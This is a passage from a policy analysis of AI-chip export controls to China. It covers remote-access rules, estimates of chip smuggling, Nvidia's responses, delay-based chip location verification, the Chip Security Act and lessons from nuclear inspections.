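The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the chips will be used, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The monthly reports required to exempt American-owned recipients must list each party's ultimate parent and the product, quantity and TPP, according to the National Law Review. BIS could compare these reports with the findings of later inspections, but a company hiding its ownership could name a false parent. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from their countries.

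The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because no chip is exported. An operator in Johor would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, but under this rule an operator in Texas would not. American officials could investigate more easily in Texas, but they wouldn't learn of the rental from a licence application.

#### An old rule with a new meaning

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule on chips exported "for an entity" in China. It now maintains that the phrase always covered a data centre if a Chinese remote user used more than half of its computing. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

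On this reading, the Jakarta sale may have needed a licence, although the lawyers who discussed it in 2025 thought it did not. Cloud providers that followed Nvidia's 51% guideline would have narrowly complied with the rules.

WilmerHale contrasts the new interpretation with BIS's earlier advice and questions whether Congress has given the agency power over every part of the new rule. Until a court decides whether the interpretation stands, it will be hard to say which earlier rentals were evasion and which were ordinary business. China and the United States had the same problem with the M-11 missile because they had never agreed on what China's promise covered.

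### What a promise would have to name

If the American chip designers had promised only not to ship AI chips to China, AMD could have licensed an AI chip design there, TSMC could have made chips for Sophgo, and Indosat could have rented Blackwells to INF without any designer breaking that promise. A voluntary restraint would need to name these activities, and it could use definitions from a statute only if the parties agreed to them.

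Ownership is the most familiar problem. A restraint's wording would have to follow control through every layer of ownership, because multiplying the shares held at each layer would have missed Sugon's control of Hygon. It would also need a minimum threshold for minority stakes such as Inspur's, and it would have to cover domestic sales, or RiCloud and Aivres could keep buying. A broad definition could catch many honest companies that have a Chinese investor somewhere.

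A clause on designs would need to cover licences, technical help and joint development as well as finished files. It would have to take effect before any transfer because a supplier can't take back a design it has shared, although it can stop future chip shipments. Toolmakers keep some leverage over buyers by maintaining the equipment they sell, but a designer has no such leverage after handing over the files.

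To cover manufacturing services, a voluntary restraint would need promises from the foundries and packaging firms, because Nvidia can't promise on TSMC's behalf. The transistor count in the American rule could serve as a common test, and outsiders could buy finished products and take them apart, as TechInsights did. Very few foundries can make leading AI chips, so a handful of signatures might be enough.

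Remote access would be much harder to cover. The restraint would need a threshold for rented computing, preferably based on each customer's total across all operators, and would have to include data centres in the signatories' own countries. Hundreds of cloud companies can rent out chips, and most would never sign, so chip designers and server makers would have to write the limit into their sales contracts. Those contracts would also have to give them the right to see who an operator's customers are and to cut off supplies if the operator refuses to disclose them.

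## Estimates of how many restricted chips get through

Whether these gaps are worth closing depends partly on how many chips pass through them. Nobody records the number, so researchers infer it from trade data, prices, court papers and missing servers. Their estimates all concern US export controls, which are compulsory, though officials seldom verify compliance after delivery.

### Two older methods

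Economists often estimate smuggling by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. In 2004 Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared what Hong Kong reported sending to mainland China with what China reported receiving. Importers could save money by lying to Chinese customs, while exporters had little reason to mislead Hong Kong's. The gap between the two records grew with the tax rate, with evasion rising about 3% for each extra percentage point.

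In 2008 Fisman, Peter Moustakerski and Wei studied shipping routes instead. They found that a larger share of a product reached China through Hong Kong, rather than directly, when China's tariff on it was higher, even though the detour did not legally reduce the tax. They inferred that some Hong Kong traders specialised in evasion.

Comparing export and import records can reveal smuggling only if one set is accurate, and chip smugglers lie to the exporting country too. Export filings in the Texas case described chips as adapters, and other smugglers relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Customs categories also group restricted chips with ordinary computer parts. A detour through a third country is a better clue, but Malaysia has built so many data centres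 that most large deliveries there could be legitimate.

In a 2010 paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara used share prices to look for illegal arms sales. They looked at events that suddenly increased or reduced fighting in countries under an arms embargo. A company that obeys the embargo gains nothing when fighting increases, and may lose, because the embargo will probably last longer. If a company's shares rise instead, investors may be expecting it to sell arms illegally. Across all companies they found no significant effect, but shares did rise for companies based in countries where the consequences of getting caught were probably milder.

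That method would not work for Nvidia. The company was worth about $3.6 trillion in early December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists suspicious purchases totaling about $5 billion, or 0.14% of Nvidia's value, and the share price can move by more than that on an ordinary day. The method might work for a small reseller with listed shares.

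### Epoch AI's two counts

Epoch AI counts smuggled chips both when they disappear from lawful supply chains and when they go on sale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

For the first count, Epoch AI collected 12 cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s because many were the more powerful Blackwells. Two cases, Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up almost nine tenths of that computing power.

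The Super Micro and Megaspeed figures are both upper limits. The first includes everything Company-1 bought, and the second includes all of the about 50,000 chips that Nvidia failed to find when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of Company-1's purchases, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then subtracts about 20% to allow for inaccurate reports and divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light, for which its central guess is 25%.

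The calculation is easy to follow by hand. Taking the middle of both ranges and adding the ten smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Then

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random, gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the hand calculation, changing only the detection rate gives 191,000 at 80% and 1.53 million at 10%, so that rate accounts for almost the whole range. Epoch AI gives the rate's upper limit as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

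The central guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI argues that detection should be more common than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but tax offices receive a return from every taxpayer, and the lack of an equivalent for chip resellers suggests a lower rate. On the other hand, a few huge schemes seem to account for most of the volume, and those are the hardest to hide.

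For the second count, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips each. At 1,600 chips each, 75 dealers would sell 120,000 in a year, but one or two very large dealers can push the total far higher. A dealer called Gate of the Era reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking the H20. After allowing for chips that never pass through such dealers, Epoch AI reaches a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

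Dealers talk to reporters because selling these chips is legal in China. They have a reason to exaggerate their stock, and several may be advertising the same servers.

Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the first, and gets a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than either simulation's own range. Averaging narrows the range when the simulations' errors are unrelated, but both simulations use some of the same press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

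Epoch AI estimates that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through lawful imports and its own production. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's computing power at the median estimate, a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Under a voluntary restraint, the first count could not use indictments, but the second might be easier because dealers would have less to fear from foreign police.

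### Other estimates

CNAS published the best-known earlier estimate in June 2025. It modelled two routes for 2024: shell companies that bought small quantities from resellers, and real cloud companies that bought large quantities and sent some of them on to China. Its median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training models.

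CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI compares both estimates with its own (90% ranges in brackets):

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
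|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers handled newer chips. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its method for counting dealers from CNAS, so the rough agreement between the estimates does not confirm them.

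C4ADS (2026) used documents instead of a model. It found Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 that show universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. It also found 50 shipments in trade data for 2023 to 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million and went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At the same price per chip, those shipments would contain about 440 chips.

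The C4ADS figures add up to only about a thousandth of Epoch AI's total. They are a minimum, because C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in documents, and smugglers usually avoid naming them. The figures are mainly useful for identifying buyers. Most of the institutions buying the chips have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

Investigators can also look for the chips themselves. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 Nvidia B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom because the servers' monitoring software was visible from outside. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* notes that Lava could not say where the chips physically were. This method finds only chips whose operators leave such software exposed, so it can't give a total either.

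### Nvidia's half of one percent

Nvidia responded to the Lava report by saying that governments, researchers and the media had all found "insignificant diversion," which it put at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases."

It is unclear what total the half-percent figure refers to. Nvidia mentioned "tens of millions" of its chips in approved countries, and half a percent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, not far below the CNAS estimate for all of 2024. The half-percent figure also covers only schemes that reached a court.

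Epoch AI's median estimate is small as a share of the world's AI computing power, at roughly 3%, but the same chips make up about a third of China's. The controls exist to limit China's computing power, so they should be judged by the share of China's total.

Nvidia also described smuggling as tiny compared with the "ocean of domestic compute" that China already has. The available figures don't support this. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, gives 400,000 Ascend 910C chips as the high end of public estimates for Huawei in 2025. If each chip has about 60% of the performance of an H100, that would be 240,000 H100-equivalents, half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in that year. The two figures measure performance differently, but the gap is large.

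Nvidia has a better case on proof. Epoch AI's estimate of 282,000 H100-equivalents falls to about 59,000 if one leaves out Megaspeed and, among the Super Micro servers, counts only the $510 million worth that prosecutors specifically say went to China. Much of what remains is also unproven.

The Megaspeed evidence has become more confusing since Epoch AI published its estimate. Nvidia's audit had found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but did not say how many were in those warehouses. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia told officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, also cites a report in The Information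 that a former Megaspeed executive helped to arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, which would be more than half of Epoch AI's estimate. The report relies on two unnamed people, and nobody knows how many of these chips are already counted in other cases. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has changed his position on whether the company's chips are being smuggled. In May 2025 he dismissed the idea by pointing out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, according to NDTV Profit's *Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," but maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted anything. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising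 Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him attributing the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer."

Two days earlier he had told House members that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had diverted nothing. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he also indicated that he did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed (Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*). His assurance is therefore weak evidence.

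### What a leaky restraint still withholds

The controls should be judged against how much computing power China would have had without them, so even if a third of its computing power is smuggled, that would not by itself show that they failed.

McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's total, the total is about 22 million, and a Chinese share of 20% would be 4.4 million. China got about 1.2 million lawfully. On these assumptions, the controls reduced China's lawful supply by 3.2 million, and smuggling replaced about a fifth of that, or between a tenth and a half across Epoch AI's range.

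This calculation is very rough and probably overstates the controls' effect. American companies have been buying AI chips so fast that China's share might have fallen anyway, and Chinese companies could make up more of the loss by renting chips. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Still, leakage would have to be near the top of the estimates to cancel even half of the controls' effect.

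#### Prices and repairs

Restricted chips resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. In three of its cases, the buyers paid $120 million for 2,400 chips, $230 million for 4,800 and $103 million for about 2,000, or about $50,000 a chip in each case. With a markup of 1.5 to 2 times, a company with a fixed budget gets half to two thirds as many chips as it would at the manufacturer's price. It also can't easily send a broken server back to the manufacturer.

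If chips leaked freely, competition between smugglers would reduce the premium on smuggled chips to little more than the cost of moving them. The premium suggests that the controls still have some effect, but it also funds the smuggling. Under the diversion condition, a reseller who risks losing only the goods will continue unless enforcers stop between a third and a half of shipments. Epoch AI's central guess is that only a quarter of smuggling is ever detected, and by then the chips are often gone.

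Prices give mixed evidence of a chip shortage in China. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests the shortage was not severe. More recently, Tom's Hardware reported that servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Demand for AI chips has been strong everywhere, so the controls may explain only part of that rise.

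#### Who gets the chips

Smuggled chips go to whoever will pay the most, so smuggling can do more damage than you would expect from the number of chips. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that Chinese developers were still training their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. CNAS found that two of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training.

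How much leakage is tolerable also depends on the restraint's purpose. A leak of a few thousand chips matters little if the aim is to keep China's AI industry as a whole behind. If the aim is to keep chips away from weapons laboratories, the 56 that C4ADS found in universities and institutes could already be too many, and no restraint that leaks at anything like the estimated rate could achieve that aim.

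#### Chinese production

Before the scandal over Megaspeed, Huang argued that restrictions were helping Chinese competitors to grow. The South African embargo is a reason to take this seriously, since South Africa emerged from it as an arms exporter. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, disagrees. He calculates that even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, it would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year, and 2% in 2027. Huawei also planned 2026 chips with a lower TPP than its best existing chip.

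McGuire's figures are strong evidence that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the next few years. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s, when factories that Chinese firms are building now may have improved. They also suggest that smuggling is more important, because each smuggled chip adds more when China can produce fewer of its own.

### The chips that the United States licensed

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence figures that the US government normally keeps secret. The Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The companies had asked for 3.4 million. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links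 to the Chinese military.

An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the government approved more computing power in six months than Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years. McGuire had warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. The companies requested more than three million, and the government approved fewer than one million.

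Very few of the chips arrived. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee that shipments had started but were very few. Nvidia said in an August filing that it had sold China only a small quantity because the Chinese government restricts such purchases, according to Gândul's Romanian report *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*, which cites the Associated Press. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, less than 5% of the approved total.

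For most of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the US government to keep H200s out of China. McGuire had explained Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing still restricted imports of better chips after the US allowed their sale, so it now seems at least as likely that Beijing wanted to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

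Lawful sales also affect smuggling. Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall when the United States first lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025. A government could end smuggling by licensing every sale, but China would then have far more chips. The amount of smuggling is therefore a poor measure of a restraint unless it is considered alongside the number of chips that can be sold lawfully.

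The published figures show approvals and not deliveries, so outsiders can't use them to check Nvidia's voluntary halt to H200 sales in China.

Congress may soon make part of the restraint harder to reverse. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package as the Match Act, would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Eastland reports that it also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, tried in 2025 to give American companies first claim on AI chips, but Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep that bill out of the defence package. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so the new ban would apparently leave it under case-by-case licensing. Nvidia could start selling it to China again if it got licences and Beijing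 let the buyers accept delivery.

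## Technical trials of chip location checks

Delay-based location checking remotely estimates where a chip is by timing how long a message takes to reach it and come back. Network researchers have located ordinary computers this way since at least 2004. Locating AI chips is harder because some owners have a strong reason to cheat.

### How a delay sets a maximum distance

The check needs a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, and a chip with its own secret key. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have such a key and use it to prove their identity cryptographically, a process called attestation.

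1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and confirms, with a matching public key, that this particular chip made the signature.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old answer. Another computer can't answer for the chip unless it has a copy of the key. It could forward the challenge to the real chip, but the message would still have to travel all the way there and back.

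Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message travels the distance twice, so a chip that answers in t milliseconds is at most

200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

away. Shenzhen, where vendors openly sell restricted H100s according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A chip there can't answer a Singapore server over fibre in less than about 26 milliseconds.

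| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible answer over fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 9 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14.3 ms |
| Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan | 1,970 km | 19.7 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

Real answers are slower because cables bend, routers delay messages and the chip needs time to sign, so the response time gives only the chip's maximum distance. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers in 8 milliseconds, it must be within 800 km of Singapore, which rules out both Chinese cities in the table. If it takes 30 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km, so it might be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a poor connection.

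Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could obscure a chip's location by sending its traffic over a longer route. This would mislead a system that tries to locate every chip, but it wouldn't defeat a rule that a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur must respond within, say, 10 milliseconds, because the added delay would make the chip fail the check.

Avellar and Grunewald also warn that private fibre and faster links can shorten the delay, which is harder to deal with. Signals through air or space travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a strict verifier should allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. At that speed, a chip in Shenzhen could in theory answer a server in Singapore in about 17 milliseconds, and one in Sanya in about 13. To rule out both, the server would have to accept only answers that arrive within 13 milliseconds. A chip in Bangkok could not answer that quickly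 over ordinary fibre, so honest Thai operators would need a closer landmark. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely.

Verifiers can reduce some of the error by sending many challenges from each landmark and keeping the fastest answer, since congestion can only slow a message. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all their circles overlap, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes using a dozen or more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that can prove facts about their own use, points out that a landmark very close to the chip can be very precise. An answer in half a millisecond puts the chip within 50 km of the landmark. Satellite navigation would be even more precise, but its signals are weak inside a data centre and an owner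 could feed the receiver false ones.

### What Nvidia and researchers have tried

A rudimentary version of the check has worked on H100s, according to Avellar and Grunewald, but they give no figure for its accuracy, so it's hard to know how useful the prototype was. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur replied to a server in Singapore in 8 milliseconds, the check could show that the chip was outside China, but if the reply took 25 milliseconds, the check could not rule out Hainan.

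In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own location check, an optional software update. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* cited an Nvidia official as saying that it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. The update was to come first to Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was looking for ways to support two older generations, Hopper (including the H100 and H200) and Ampere (including the A100).

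Nvidia's announcement that month, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, presented the product mainly as a way to spot overheating, power spikes and failing parts. The company later released it as Fleet Intelligence, free to owners of its data-centre chips.

*Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* describes a small program, called an agent, that the customer installs on each server to send readings to a cloud service. Once a day, or on request, the agent also collects a signed record of each chip's firmware and settings. A separate Nvidia service compares the record with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The agent can read the system but not change it, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects.

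Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia. But Nvidia says the agent streams readings to a service that Nvidia manages. Perhaps the newspaper meant that Nvidia's compliance staff don't see the data. That would be a weaker reassurance to customers, and it would also make the tool less useful for catching diversion.

Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. For Hopper chips, Fleet Intelligence provides monitoring without the signed proof, so an auditor would have to trust software on the operator's own machine. The chips in the Texas case were H100s and H200s, which are both Hopper chips.

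*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's signed attestation establishes a chip's identity and firmware state, but not its physical location. In its description of the released product, Nvidia doesn't mention delay measurement. It says customers can view their chips by "compute zones", groups of servers enrolled at the same site. If the operator chooses the zone, the tool records where the operator says the chips are. Nvidia may have the delay check ready or may already use it privately, but its published design doesn't support the claim that the tool verifies location.

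Attestation can still detect fake servers, such as the replicas with convincing stickers that prosecutors say Company-1 kept in its warehouse, because a machine that doesn't work can't sign a challenge.

CBS News reported that, by Nvidia's count, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is at most about half a percent of the tens of millions of GPUs that the company says are in service in approved countries. The count shows that the software runs at scale, but it does not show that it works against smugglers, because most of those owners had presumably chosen to install it.

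### Costs

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5–12.5 million a year. For 100,000 chips, the network would cost $25–125 a chip each year, and for a million chips a tenth of that. Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks, so a year of the network would cost about as much as four racks at the high estimate. The estimate covers running the check but not investigating the chips that fail it.

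The usual alternatives are much more labour-intensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found the delay check more cost-effective than physical inspection. It recommends relying mainly on the delay check, supported by a small number of inspections.

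Avellar and Grunewald rate ten verification methods, and the delay check is the only one they consider both highly effective and non-invasive. They also label it "novel", so the rating is a forecast. Nobody has yet tested the check against owners who were trying to beat it.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond to a location check only when it has power and a network connection, so the check doesn't work while the chip is in a crate, on a ship or in a warehouse, where much of the alleged diversion took place. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Apple's Find My, which can locate lost keys because strangers' phones pick up their signal. But the owner of a chip in a Chinese data centre can block its connection to the landmarks.

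In practice, the check would show which chips are missing but seldom where they have gone. To identify missing chips, a verifier needs a register of every chip sold and its declared site, and a deadline for each chip's first response. A short deadline could wrongly flag honest startups, which sometimes order servers before they have a building. But if Company-1 had been given 90 days to connect its servers, the first alarm would have come about two months after $510 million worth of them had left for China.

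A chip that stops responding to location checks may have broken rather than been smuggled. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year. At that rate, about 4,500 chips would fail each year in a fleet of a million, and a smuggler could claim that missing chips had broken. The verifier could ask to see the broken chips.

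AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an imperfect check would still help, since an early warning lets BIS investigate sooner. That is right, but by the time a chip misses its deadline, the reseller has probably been paid. In the earlier example, a reseller gained 50 on every 100 worth of chips and could start again under a new name for 10, so it would divert the chips even if the check were certain to expose it. An established cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips would have much more to lose.

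#### Keys and servers

The method depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone copied the key into a computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer the location check while the chip ran in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract keys. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware rather than by a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but fingerprinting would have to work as well on many thousands of nearly identical chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* instead recommends stronger physical protection for the key.

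The landmarks' operators must also be honest, since they can report whatever delay they like. Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to run the landmarks. BIS could audit the results for a legal control, but under a voluntary restraint by Nvidia, the company would be checking its own promise. Because Nvidia also controls how chips get their keys, it could in principle give a valid key to a machine in Singapore that answered for a chip elsewhere. There is no sign that Nvidia has done this. But an independent check would need outsiders to run the landmarks and someone to compare the number of keys with the number of chips made by the foundry and packaging firms.

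Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip. The 2,304 Blackwells in Jakarta were at the location listed in their paperwork, so they would have passed every check while INF Tech used them from Shanghai.

### The Chip Security Act

All trials so far have been voluntary. The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory, and it was close to becoming law in early December 2026.

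Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version covered the high-performance chips and computers in two categories of the US control list. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate later added a version to its annual defence bill through a manager's amendment. Eastland reported that the text had changed little by the time lawmakers cleared it for the final package along with the Match Act.

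The draft bill would accept inspections of facilities or declarations by companies in place of delay measurements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. If the Commerce Department's rules accepted declarations alone, the restraint would be compulsory but barely verified.

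#### Whether it can be done

The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's industry group, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But that November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

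Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But his account is consistent with Nvidia having privately demonstrated a location feature months before the association called the idea potentially infeasible. AI Frontiers also argues that the chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmarks, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update.

The association has a stronger case when it calls the checks "untested". Building a check is much easier than building one that withstands a well-funded smuggler, and no one is known to have attempted the harder task in the H100 prototype or Nvidia's private demonstrations. Foster and the association may therefore both be right about different things. Infeasibility is a weak objection to the bill, though, because the text Avellar and Grunewald quote calls only for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate"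 when the bill becomes law.

### Fears of surveillance and remote shutdown

China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could give the United States a backdoor into Chinese systems, TRT World reports. Nvidia denies this, and said in its December 2025 announcement that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Beijing has repeatedly denounced the Chip Security Act and the two related bills as attempts to use trade and technology as weapons, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

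The suspicion has some basis. heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* relays a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that American authorities intercepted some server shipments and hid trackers in them. Such trackers could follow a server in transit, which a delay check can't do. But buyers who hear about them will find it harder to believe that a later software update does only what the manufacturer claims.

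Opponents of the bill compare it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed to let the US government read messages. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, replies that the text explicitly forbids such back doors. The comparison is also technically weak, because a chip can sign a random number without revealing any of the data it is processing.

Remote shutdown is a more reasonable worry. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the think tank where Grunewald works, suggests that regulators could one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. Foster plans a further bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would check the licence before the chip could connect. The delay check includes neither measure, though either would make a smuggled chip much less valuable. But a buyer in Malaysia or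 the Gulf has to consider what American law may require of the same chips in five years, and a supplier that imposed location checks on its own could lose that buyer to a rival that didn't.

Surveillance is easier to limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a location check in which the chip contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, measures the delay, and signs only a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area". The verifier learns that the owner is complying and very little else, which is close to the kind of inspection that Coe and Vaynman found would always allow a deal. This check requires hardware that can measure and report accurately while the owner has it, and the owner has to trust that the hardware does nothing more.

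## Inspection experience and the design of a verified AI hardware restraint

A location check can show that a chip has stopped responding, but someone still has to look for it in person. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work since the 1960s, and their best-known failure came from inspecting only the sites a government had declared.

### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its promise not to build nuclear weapons was legally binding. Inspectors from the IAEA came about twice a year to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared, most of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. That material was there, but Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, at sites it had not declared and in parts of Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. The inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security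 Council gave them much wider powers.

Avellar and Grunewald partly blame the IAEA's mechanical, site-by-site routine. The agency later began to judge each country on everything it could learn about that country's nuclear work. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA has offered to states since 1997, lets inspectors visit places outside the declared sites, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. Inspectors also use satellite pictures and tips from governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services and not from its own work. AI chips leave no such traces, so chip inspectors would depend even more on records and informants.

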